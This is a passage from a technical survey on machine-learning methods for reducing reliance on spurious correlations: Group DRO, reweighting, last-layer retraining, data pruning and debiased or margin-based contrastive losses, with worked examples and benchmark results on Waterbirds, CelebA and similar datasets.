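where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training samples in group *g*. A predictor that uses only the background, with 95% confidence, has an average loss of 0.199 but a loss of 3.00 on the conflicting groups. One that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.325 in every group. ERM therefore favours the background and Group DRO the bird. By the worst-group measure, even a model that always gives both classes 50% (loss 0.693) does better than the background predictor.

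The training algorithm keeps a weight *q*<sub>g</sub> for each group, with all weights summing to one. At each step it draws a sample (*x*, *y*) from some group *g*, raises that group's weight according to the loss, rescales all the weights, and then updates the network:

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell(\theta;x,y)},\qquad q\leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{h}q_{h}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

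Here η<sub>q</sub> and η<sub>θ</sub> are step sizes. If η<sub>q</sub> is 0.1, the four bird groups start with equal weights, and the background predictor's losses stay fixed, the two conflicting groups together hold 95% of the weight after ten samples from each group. Sagawa and colleagues found this gradual update more stable than switching to the worst group at every step. They proved that it converges for convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

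Group DRO fails when the network can memorise its training set, because every group's training loss then falls to almost zero and there is no worst group left to correct. With standard settings and training to convergence, Group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 41.1% on that of CelebA, where ERM scored the same. Increasing the penalty on large weights to at least 1,000 times its default prevented memorisation and raised these scores to 84.6% and 86.7%. The same penalty did not help ERM, whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, because a network that can no longer fit all the training data loses accuracy on the rare groups first. Adding a term *C*/√*n*<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, because small groups overfit more, raised Group DRO's scores to 90.5% and 87.8%.

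Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods after searching the same range of penalties and stopping times for each. In MultiNLI, the third dataset in this comparison, the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are correlated with contradictions.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
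| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting alone achieves most of the gain on the two image datasets. It does slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI, apparently because it gives the rarest group too much weight relative to the others.

The main drawback of Group DRO, as Nguyen (2022) points out in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, is that it needs a group label for every training example. The labels don't have to be perfect, however. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

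### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal uses the attribute labels to make the attribute unreadable from the representation. A second classifier, the adversary *h*, tries to predict the attribute *a* from the output of the encoder *e*, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. With *c* as the ordinary head, the objective is

$$\min_{e,c}\ \max_{h}\ \ L_{y}\bigl(c(e(x)),y\bigr)-\lambda\,L_{a}\bigl(h(e(x)),a\bigr),$$

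where *L*<sub>y</sub> and *L*<sub>a</sub> are the losses for predicting the class and the attribute, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the removal. A common implementation is gradient reversal. The adversary learns from its gradient as usual, but the gradient changes sign and is scaled by λ before it reaches the encoder, so the same signal improves the adversary and teaches the encoder to defeat it.

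Adversarial training can be unstable because the encoder and the adversary have opposite aims. In the simplest such game, one player changes a number *u* to lower the product *uv* while the other changes *v* to raise it. The equilibrium is at *u* = *v* = 0, but if both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, each round multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + η²), and they spiral outwards. If the adversary is weak, the encoder can defeat it while a newly trained probe still finds the attribute. Reversed gradients also push the encoder toward features that make the adversary confidently wrong. This doesn't hide a binary attribute, because flipping the predictions of a classifier that is always wrong recovers it.

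Stojnić and colleagues used alternating adversarial training for the extra layer that hides JPEG settings. They trained the adversary with the layer fixed, then the layer with the adversary fixed, and repeated the cycle. The layer's loss rewards making the adversary as uncertain as possible, rather than making it wrong. It also keeps each vector close to the original and pushes apart the vectors of images that share a JPEG setting. The layer did not remove all the JPEG information, since a new probe could still identify the setting more often than chance.

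Even stable adversarial training would conflict with accuracy. If a representation contains no information about the background, the model must predict "waterbird" equally often over water and over land. But in the bird example, waterbirds appear in 95% of the images over water and 5% of those over land, so the model would misclassify at least 45% of the training images on average. A representation that identified the bird perfectly would let the adversary guess the background correctly 95% of the time. Applying the adversary separately within each class removes this conflict, but leaves it only 25 conflicting images per class to learn from.

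### Upweighting the errors of a biased model

When attribute labels are missing, a model that relies on the shortcut can help find the conflicting samples, since those are the ones it tends to get wrong. Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side, one deliberately biased and the other debiased. The biased network minimises a generalised cross-entropy,

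$$\text{GCE}(p_y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1,$$

where *p*<sub>y</sub> is the probability it gives to the labelled class. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p*<sub>y</sub><sup>q</sup>. With *q* = 0.7, a sample that already has probability 0.95 keeps 96% of its gradient, while one with probability 0.05 keeps only 12%. The network therefore concentrates on samples that it finds easy early in training, most of which are bias-aligned.

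The debiased network uses cross-entropy (CE) with a weight for each sample:

$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}_{B}(x)}{\text{CE}_{B}(x)+\text{CE}_{D}(x)}.$$

The subscripts *B* and *D* denote the biased and debiased networks. If the biased network has learned the background rule and the debiased one still performs at chance, an aligned bird image has weight 0.07 and a conflicting one 0.81. The 50 conflicting images then account for 38% of the total weight instead of 5%.

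The method raised unbiased accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% on Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned samples, and from 17.9% to 31.7% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Group DRO, which used the attribute labels, reached 59.7% and 29.3%. Because Group DRO depends heavily on regularisation, this comparison does not show that the labels are unnecessary.

Learning from Failure assumes that the attribute is easier to learn than the class. When Nam and colleagues reversed the task, so that colour was the class and the digit was the biased attribute, ordinary training scored 99.97% on unbiased data. The correlation was the same, but the network did not rely on the digit because colour was easier to learn. An attribute about as hard to learn as the class is a greater problem for the method, because the biased network's errors then no longer clearly identify the conflicting samples.

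*Just Train Twice* (2021) presents a simpler method, JTT, which trains the two models one after the other. The first is an ordinary ERM model with regularisation and no artificial bias. Its errors on the training set form a set *E*, and the second model minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),\qquad \lambda>1.$$

If the first model follows the background rule exactly, *E* contains the 50 conflicting images, and λ = 19 balances the groups. If it trains long enough to memorise them, *E* is empty and the second model is trained with ordinary ERM. JTT therefore depends heavily on regularising the first model. It also upweights mislabelled images, because the first model's predictions tend to disagree with their incorrect labels. JTT needs group labels only on a small validation set, to choose its settings.

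### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, leave the encoder as ERM produced it and replace only the head. Their procedure, Deep Feature Reweighting, has five steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the biased training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
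3. From held-out data with group labels, keep every sample of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Compute the representations of these samples and fit a new linear head by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random subsets until there are ten heads, and average their weights.

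The two-cue predictor from the earlier loss calculation shows why this can work. It gives the background a weight of 2.94 and the bird 2.20, so the background determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. In group-balanced data, the background carries no information about the class. A head refitted on that data would give the background zero weight and keep the bird at 2.20, which would make accuracy 90% in every group with the same encoder.

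The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets where Kirichenko and colleagues report it.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) |
| JTT | tuning | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) |
| ERM on equal-sized groups | training and tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | training and tuning | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
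| Last-layer retraining | fitting the head and tuning | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |

Retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by about four points on each. Only the penalty strength needs tuning, and fitting takes minutes on one graphics processor once the representations are available.

The comparison with Group DRO is slightly uneven because last-layer retraining fits its head to validation images, which the other methods in the table use only to choose settings. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, so the new head learns from conflicting images that Group DRO never trains on. Kirichenko and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that anyone who has group-labelled data should use it to improve the model as well as to tune it.

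The new head also needs data that the encoder has not seen, as refitting on the original training set worked much less well. A likely reason is that the encoder has memorised the training images, so it may already separate the conflicting ones by their individual details. Nguyen avoids the need for extra data by training the encoder on one part of the training set and the head on another. His method compared favourably with Group DRO and JTT.

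### Is the representation biased, or only the head?

If a new head is enough to debias a classifier, the encoder must already have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues argue this using versions of Waterbirds in which the background matches the class to different degrees. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version, then tested it on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

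| Agreement in training | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When no background interfered, even the network trained without conflicting images recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether robust training produces a better encoder. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for the ERM model and 90.6% for the Group DRO model. Refitting both heads on balanced data changed these scores to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ERM after refitting. Refitting did not improve the best Group DRO models, except on a satellite dataset whose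 test images came from later years. Group DRO thus seems to work mainly by finding a good head.

However, these encoders learned from more than the biased data, because they were first pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a head to balanced Waterbirds images on top of a pretrained ResNet-50, without training the encoder on Waterbirds, and reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the encoder as well raised this only to 92.9%. With a larger network and a larger pretraining set, accuracy was 94.0% without training the encoder on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially when large-scale pretraining is involved.

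Experiments without pretraining give more mixed results. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, in which the top half shows a handwritten zero or one (the biased attribute) and the bottom half shows a harder picture (the class). When the two halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, a new head trained on balanced data recognized the lower picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. At 100% agreement, the original networks scored zero on their worst group. A new head still did well if the lower half showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. Networks can therefore learn the intended feature despite a near-perfect correlation, but a perfect one can suppress that feature when it is much more complex than the shortcut. A perfect correlation also leaves no conflicting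 samples in the training set from which to build balanced data.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on coloured digits, representations learned with ERM contained less information about the digit as the correlation between digit and colour grew stronger. With JTT, the representation kept much more information about the digit than about colour, even at high correlations, and worst-group accuracy was higher than with ERM. JTT only reweights the samples, yet here it changed what the encoder learned, whereas Izmailov and colleagues found little such effect in pretrained networks.

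Some useful information may also be lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new classifier to selected features from all layers, not just the last. Worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several standard benchmarks, which suggests that earlier layers contained useful information missing from the final representation. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

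Refitting only a network's head on images with altered textures can make it rely more on shape, but the effect is smaller than that of training the whole network on such images. When an image's shape and texture suggest different classes, an ImageNet ResNet-50 classifies by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the head. A network trained entirely on the altered images reached 81.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.3%, compared with 65.1% for the network with the new head.

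Whether retraining the final layer (the head) is enough to remove bias depends on how the encoder was trained. If the encoder already separates the classes after pretraining, most of the bias is in the head, and retraining it is a strong baseline that takes little compute. If the encoder is trained only on the biased data, and the intended feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut, the encoder can lose information that no head can recover. Methods that change the encoder, including contrastive ones, are more useful in that case.

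### Pruning and memorisation-guided debiasing

Another approach keeps ERM for the final model and removes samples from the training set. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (2025), Mulchandani and Kim found that a small number of samples that combine a simple spurious feature with a difficult intended one can be enough to make a model rely mainly on the spurious feature. An example is an image of a hard-to-identify bird in front of a clearly visible lake. Fazla and Hashemi build on this finding. Pruning removes such images and leaves aligned images in which the bird is easy to recognise.

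Fazla and Hashemi need separate difficulty scores for the background and the bird, because a single score based on an ordinary model's loss would mostly measure whether the background fits the class. They first train a deliberately biased model. After every epoch, they set the weight of sample *i* to exp(−ℓ<sub>i</sub>/*m*), where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is its loss and *m* is the median loss. This gives more weight in the next epoch to samples with low loss, which are mostly those whose background fits the class.

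They then freeze this model and train another with the loss

$$\ell\bigl(y,\ f_c(x)+\log f_s(x)\bigr),$$

where *f*<sub>s</sub>(*x*) contains the class probabilities of the biased model and *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) the scores of the new one. The background has already contributed through *f*<sub>s</sub>, so *f*<sub>c</sub> can lower the loss mainly by learning about the bird. The average loss of each model over its training epochs gives the two scores, an inexpensive substitute for measuring how far a network has to memorise a sample.

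The selection algorithm clusters the images by how hard their backgrounds were for the biased model. It takes images from the hard cluster, which should be mostly conflicting, until it has filled the quota or used them all. Any remaining images come from the easy cluster. For a large quota, it chooses the images with the easiest birds, and for a small one, it samples across all levels of difficulty to preserve variety. With a quota of 10%, a Waterbirds subset has 479 images, so the 240 conflicting images in the training set could make up half of it.

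The table gives the worst-group accuracy of ERM models trained on different datasets. In the coloured digits, 99.5% of samples are aligned. MetaShift contains photographs grouped by context, and UrbanCars-B contains car images.

| Training data | Group labels | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, classes balanced | no | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
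| All, groups balanced | yes | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Random 10% | no | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Random 10%, groups balanced | yes | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Selected 10% | no | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, the selected images do about as well as a random subset with balanced groups. The benefit there seems to come from finding the conflicting samples without labels, with the difficulty of the remaining images adding little. On the other two datasets, the selected images do better by 9 and 12 points, although the result for the balanced random subset of digits varied by about 14 points between runs. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

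Fazla and Hashemi also compare their method with other debiasing methods, but not under equal tuning. Most of the other methods' scores on Waterbirds and the coloured digits come from earlier papers. Fazla and Hashemi's own class-balanced ERM reaches 81.2% on Waterbirds, higher than the 75.2% they quote for Learning from Failure. They do not mark any scores on MetaShift or UrbanCars-B as copied. Group DRO scores 74.1% on MetaShift and 71.3% on UrbanCars-B, while last-layer retraining scores 75.2% and 77.5%. On MetaShift, neither method is clearly better than class-balanced ERM, given that results varied by one to three points between runs.

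The ERM baseline differs widely between papers. Its accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds is 60.0% or 63.7% in Sagawa et al. (depending on the tuning), 68.8% in Izmailov et al., 74.9% in Kirichenko et al., and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi, who use balanced classes. This 21-point range is far larger than the gap between Group DRO, last-layer retraining and data selection, whose best Waterbirds scores all lie between 91% and 93% with a standard ResNet-50 or the paper's default network.

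## Two errors in contrastive training: false negatives and learned shortcuts

Contrastive training acts directly on the encoder, but its standard losses can produce two unrelated errors, and correcting one does not correct the other. Without labels, some negatives belong to the anchor's class, and training pushes them away from the anchor. On biased data, the loss can be low even though the encoder still groups samples by the biased attribute.

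### False negatives

If a randomly drawn sample has probability π of having the same class as the anchor, then on average π*N* of *N* random negatives are false negatives. With 256 negatives per anchor, that is about 26 for ten equally frequent classes and between two and three for 100.

False negatives have a disproportionate influence because they tend to lie close to the anchor, and the softmax gives close candidates more weight. Suppose 10% of the negatives belong to the anchor's class and have cosine similarity 0.5 to the anchor, while the rest have similarity 0. These false negatives produce 23% of the total push away from the anchor at a temperature of 0.5, and 99% at a temperature of 0.07.

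Chuang and colleagues tested the effect of false negatives on CIFAR-10 by training one encoder with random negatives and another with negatives chosen by label from other classes. Classification was more accurate with the second encoder. Its loss is ideal but requires labels, so they derived an approximation that doesn't.

### The debiased contrastive loss

The derivation starts by writing the distribution *p* of all samples as a mixture of *p*<sup>+</sup>, the distribution of samples in the anchor's class, and *p*<sup>−</sup>, the distribution of samples in other classes:

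$$p(x')=\pi\,p^{+}(x')+(1-\pi)\,p^{-}(x').$$

Random sampling gives access to *p*, and the anchor's positives give approximate access to *p*<sup>+</sup>. Rearranging gives the unknown distribution of true negatives:

$$p^{-}(x')=\frac{p(x')-\pi\,p^{+}(x')}{1-\pi}.$$

With many negatives, the InfoNCE denominator depends on them only through the average of exp(*z*·*z*′/τ), where *z* is the anchor's vector and *z*′ that of a negative. This average follows the same formula as the distribution. Given *N* random samples with vectors *u*<sub>k</sub> and *M* positives with vectors *v*<sub>m</sub>, the estimate of the average over true negatives is

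$$g=\max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{z\cdot u_k/\tau}-\frac{\pi}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{z\cdot v_m/\tau}\right),\ e^{-1/\tau}\right\}.$$

The debiased contrastive loss uses *Ng* in place of the sum over negatives:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{debiased}}=-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau}+N g}.$$

The lower limit e<sup>−1/τ</sup> is the smallest value the true average can take, because cosine similarity is never below −1. With few samples, the subtraction can give a negative number, and the logarithm in the loss might then be undefined.

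For example, if the temperature is 1, the class probability is 0.1, and the exponentials average 1.5 over the random samples and 2.46 over the positives, the estimate is (1.5 − 0.1 × 2.46)/0.9 = 1.39. This is above the lower limit of 0.37, so clipping has no effect.

The correction does not identify which negatives are false. In this example, with 256 negatives and one positive, training pushes every random sample, including the false negatives, away about 20% harder than InfoNCE does. It also pulls the positive closer by about 20% more. If the false negatives resemble the positive, this extra pull offsets the unwanted push on the class as a whole.

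In practice the positive is usually an altered copy of the anchor, which tends to be more similar to the anchor than other images of the same class are. If those other images averaged 1.65 instead of 2.46, the correct estimate would be 1.48, and the method would subtract too much. Low temperatures magnify this error. Suppose the altered copy has similarity 0.9 to the anchor, other images of the class have 0.5, and the rest have 0. At a temperature of 0.5, which Chuang and colleagues used for images, the estimate is well above the lower limit. At 0.07, the subtracted term is about 38,000 and the average over random samples is about 127, so the estimate falls to the lower limit and the negatives no longer affect the gradient for that anchor.

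Chuang and colleagues also bound the error from using a finite number of samples. At a temperature of 1, with a class probability π of 0.1, 256 random samples and one positive, the bound is about 1.01, of which 0.62 comes from having only one positive. A second positive reduces that part to 0.44, which fits their finding that even one more positive per anchor helps noticeably. They either estimate π from data or tune it, and in their theory they assume that all classes are about equally frequent.

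### Results of the correction and later work on negatives

In 2020 Chuang and colleagues added the correction to SimCLR, a common self-supervised method that trains with InfoNCE on two altered copies of each image. Accuracy rose by 4.26 points on STL10, a set of mostly unlabelled photographs. The gain was smaller on ImageNet-100, where having 100 classes makes false negatives rarer. The correction raised the accuracy of a related contrastive method on that dataset from 73.6% to 74.6%.

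The results were mixed outside image classification. For sentence representations, the correction improved results on four of six tasks and slightly worsened them on two: classifying the sentiment of film reviews and classifying questions by type. In reinforcement learning, Chuang and colleagues report gains on all six simulated control tasks, but the best class probability differed between tasks, and no single setting beat the baseline on all six.

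*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) combines the correction with a preference for difficult negatives. The method weights each random sample in proportion to exp(β*s*), where *s* is the sample's similarity to the anchor and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the preference. It then subtracts the estimated share of the anchor's class, as before. At β = 0, the method reduces to the debiased contrastive loss.

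On STL10, this hard-negative version was 7.3 points more accurate than SimCLR and 3.2 points more accurate than the best model with the correction alone. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 3 and 1.9 points. On tinyImageNet, accuracy was 53.4% with SimCLR, 53.7% with the correction alone, and 57.0% with both the correction and hard negatives. On CIFAR-10, the small gain over SimCLR disappeared when there were many negatives.

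A larger β strengthens the preference for hard negatives, but with altered copies as positives, accuracy on images declined once β became too large. When Robinson and colleagues used labels to choose true positives, accuracy rose with β until it levelled off. They suggest that the samples closest to the anchor often share its class, so an imperfect correction does more harm as β grows. On STL10, hard negatives alone and the correction alone gave similar accuracy, and combining them gave the highest.

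Later work has not settled how to handle these samples. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) warns that removing suspected false negatives can also discard valid hard negatives. In text retrieval, where an encoder matches queries to documents, some negatives are relevant documents that nobody has labelled. *RRRA* (2025) notes that a model that needs considerably more compute can filter these out, but only during training.

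*I-Con* (2025) argues that the softmax no longer gives a probability distribution after the subtraction, which makes the method hard to extend to clustering or supervised training. It instead leaves the softmax unchanged and adds uncertainty to the target distribution, which specifies how likely each sample is to match the anchor.

### Why the correction leaves dataset bias in place

The correction uses only one property of the dataset, the class probability π. It does not use the biased attribute, so it cannot distinguish an encoder that recognises birds from one that recognises backgrounds.

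In the example of 1,000 bird images, one encoder maps every image with a water background to one vector and every image with a land background to the opposite vector. Another ignores the background and maps waterbirds to one vector and landbirds to the opposite vector. An altered copy of the anchor usually keeps both the bird and the background, so both encoders give the positive a similarity of 1. Half of all images share the anchor's background and half share its class, so both encoders also give the same average similarity over random negatives.

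With a temperature of 1 and 256 negatives, the expected standard loss is about 4.99 for both encoders. The correction, with π = 0.5, lowers it to about 3.57 for both. Because the two losses are still equal, training does not favor the encoder that uses the bird.

Removing false negatives can make the background more useful for telling the anchor from its negatives. When the anchor is a waterbird over water, about half of the random negatives show land, compared with 95% of the true negatives, which are all landbirds.

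Hard negatives are not a reliable remedy either. If the encoder has grouped images by background, the nearest images to a waterbird over water also show water. Of the 499 other water images, 25 show landbirds, which would be ideal negatives because they differ from the anchor only in the bird. The other 474 show waterbirds and are false negatives.

Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their broader-impact statement. They warn that biased data can lead to biased representations and worse performance on small groups, and that their method "may suffer from similar biases as standard contrastive learning". They leave testing this thoroughly to future research.

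### The margin condition and the ordering of distances

Even when every positive and negative is correct, a low contrastive loss does not rule out a shortcut. Barbano and colleagues explain this with a condition on similarities. Let *s*<sup>+</sup> be the anchor's similarity to a positive and *s*<sub>j</sub><sup>−</sup> its similarity to negative *j*. Every negative should be less similar to the anchor than the positive is, by at least a margin ε ≥ 0:

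$$s_j^{-}-s^{+}\le-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all } j.$$

This condition holds exactly when the largest number among −ε and all the differences *s*<sub>j</sub><sup>−</sup> − *s*<sup>+</sup> is −ε. Training can therefore aim to minimise that maximum. Because a maximum is awkward for gradient descent, they replace it with LogSumExp, a smooth approximation that takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

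$$\max\bigl(-\varepsilon,\{s_j^{-}-s^{+}\}_j\bigr)\approx\log\Bigl(e^{-\varepsilon}+\sum_j e^{s_j^{-}-s^{+}}\Bigr)=-\log\frac{e^{s^{+}}}{e^{s^{+}-\varepsilon}+\sum_j e^{s_j^{-}}}.$$

The result is called ε-InfoNCE. With ε = 0 and similarities divided by the temperature, it is the ordinary InfoNCE loss. A larger margin ε reduces the positive's term in the denominator, so training continues to pull the positive closer after InfoNCE would have nearly stopped. For example, with one negative scoring 2 below the positive, the pull on the positive is 0.12 without a margin and 0.18 with ε = 0.5. The margin cannot usefully exceed 2, the full range of cosine similarity.

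The condition compares positives with negatives but does not compare positives with one another. An encoder can therefore satisfy it while still separating samples by their biased attribute. Barbano and colleagues describe the strongest form of this problem as an ordering of distances from the anchor:

$$d^{+,b}<d^{+,b'}\le d^{-,b}-\varepsilon<d^{-,b'}-\varepsilon.$$

Here + marks samples of the anchor's class, and − marks samples of other classes. Samples marked *b* share the anchor's biased attribute, and those marked *b*′ do not. The ordering holds for every sample of each kind, but with a weaker bias it may hold for only some of them.

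| Relation to a waterbird over water | Example | Possible similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, same background | waterbird over water | 0.95 |
| Same class, different background | waterbird over land | 0.60 |
| Different class, same background | landbird over water | 0.30 |
| Different class, different background | landbird over land | −0.20 |

The illustrative similarities in the table satisfy a margin of 0.25, because every waterbird is at least 0.30 more similar to the anchor than any landbird. However, changing only the background lowers similarity to the anchor by 0.35 among waterbirds and 0.50 among landbirds. A new photograph of an unusual waterbird over land could easily end up among the landbirds, and a head trained on the same biased data could use the background as evidence. FairKL, the debiasing penalty of Barbano and colleagues, is designed to counter this ordering by background.

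### The extra condition in SupCon

With several positives, the simplest extension is to apply the margin condition to each one separately. Barbano and colleagues call the resulting loss ε-SupInfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\varepsilon\text{-SupInfoNCE}}=-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{s_i^{+}}}{e^{s_i^{+}-\varepsilon}+\sum_j e^{s_j^{-}}}.$$

The index *i* runs over positives and *j* over negatives. Each term contains only one positive. SupCon's denominator, by contrast, contains all the positives at once. Its margin version, ε-SupCon, is

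$$\mathcal{L}^{\varepsilon\text{-SupCon}}=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_i\log\frac{e^{s_i^{+}}}{\sum_t e^{s_t^{+}-\varepsilon}+\sum_j e^{s_j^{-}}},$$

where *P* is the number of positives and *t* also runs over them. At ε = 0 this is plain SupCon. The additional terms correspond to an additional condition:

$$s_t^{+}-s_i^{+}\le0\qquad\text{for all } i \text{ and } t\neq i.$$

Because the condition applies to each pair in both directions, it holds only if all positives are equally similar to the anchor. Barbano and colleagues call it non-contrastive because it involves no negatives. It pulls the whole class towards a single point, regardless of the biased attribute.

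If training reached that point, waterbirds over water and over land would have the same representation, so the bias would disappear. Barbano and colleagues argue that optimisation instead mainly brings together positives that already share the anchor's attribute, which is easier. Such pairs are also the majority. In the bird example, about 90% of same-class pairs have matching backgrounds.

The imbalance is greater on Biased-MNIST when colour and digit agree in 99.9% of training images. The experiments used batches of 256 images, so only about 23% of batches contain a conflicting image. In the other batches, all positives share the anchor's colour, so an encoder can satisfy SupCon's extra condition through colour alone. ε-SupInfoNCE exerts little further pull on these positives once the negatives are far enough away.

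Similarities recorded during training on this dataset support the argument. With ε-SupCon, most positives of the anchor's colour had similarity close to 1, while those of other colours clustered around 0. With ε-SupInfoNCE, the similarities in both groups were more spread out, and more of the differently coloured positives moved close to the anchor. Barbano and colleagues present the link to accuracy as a hypothesis because they did not isolate the extra condition from every other difference between the losses.

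The version of SupCon that averages over positives inside the logarithm has the opposite problem, a condition that is too weak. It requires only that the most similar positive be closer to the anchor than the most similar negative. On biased data, a single positive with the same background as the anchor can satisfy this requirement while all the conflicting positives remain far away. This weakness may also explain why Khosla and colleagues found this version less accurate on ordinary ImageNet.

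### Contrastive losses without a debiasing term

Barbano and colleagues tested both margin losses on Biased-MNIST without FairKL. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test data for different levels of agreement between colour and digit in training. The cross-entropy results come from an earlier paper.

| Loss | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.8% | 62.5% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
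| ε-SupCon | 24.4% | 74.4% | 84.1% | 91.1% |
| ε-SupInfoNCE | 33.2% | 73.9% | 83.7% | 91.2% |

At 99.9% agreement, both contrastive losses give higher accuracy than cross-entropy, whose accuracy is barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Models trained with the contrastive losses still misclassify about two thirds or more of the test images. ε-SupInfoNCE does better than ε-SupCon only at this setting, where each result has a standard deviation of more than three points. At 99% agreement, all three losses give almost the same accuracy.

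The improvement did not carry over to the face dataset bFFHQ. Without FairKL, Barbano and colleagues reached 54.8% accuracy on conflicting samples, compared with a published 56.9% for ordinary training. On standard datasets without an added bias, ε-SupInfoNCE beat SupCon by about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on ImageNet-100. The margin seems to improve class separation in general, which is different from removing a shortcut.

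Zhang and colleagues tested plain SupCon on Waterbirds and CelebA as a comparison for their own method, Correct-N-Contrast.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| SupCon | 62.3% | 96.8% | 61.5% | 90.4% |

SupCon made practically no difference on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by about 14 points but lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points, and the worst group was still almost 29 points below the average.

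Accuracy remained low because SupCon's encoders captured more information about the biased attribute than about the class, even though every positive and negative had a correct label. On Waterbirds, the estimated mutual information between the representations and the background was 0.48, compared with 0.36 for the class. On CelebA, it was 0.32 for gender and 0.23 for hair colour. Zhang and colleagues had expected this, since an encoder can use the background to push away a negative that differs from the anchor in both class and background.

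### Which attributes augmentations remove

In self-supervised training, which uses no class labels, the random alterations (augmentations) determine which attributes two positives share, and therefore which ones the encoder can use to match them.

Robinson and colleagues consider an idealised setting with infinitely many negatives, each as hard as possible while still belonging to another class. They prove that the best encoder in this setting gives both members of every positive pair the same representation. When the pair consists of altered copies of one image, this encoder can use only what the alterations leave unchanged.

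Suppose the training images show coloured digits and the augmentation changes the colour at random. One copy of a red 3 may turn green and the other blue, so the digit's shape still helps to identify the pair but its colour does not. If the augmentation only crops the images slightly, both copies stay red, and colour remains a useful cue.

Cropping does not remove a background in the same way. Two crops of a gull over the sea may both contain water, while only one contains much of the gull. Water is then a better cue than the gull for matching the crops. DINO encoders retain camera traces for a similar reason.

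Augmentations can therefore reduce bias only if someone knows how to alter the biased attribute without altering the class. Colour and blur are easy to change, but no simple image operation changes the apparent age or gender of a face. An augmentation can also remove useful information. Random colour changes would help a digit classifier but harm one that distinguishes ripe fruit from unripe.

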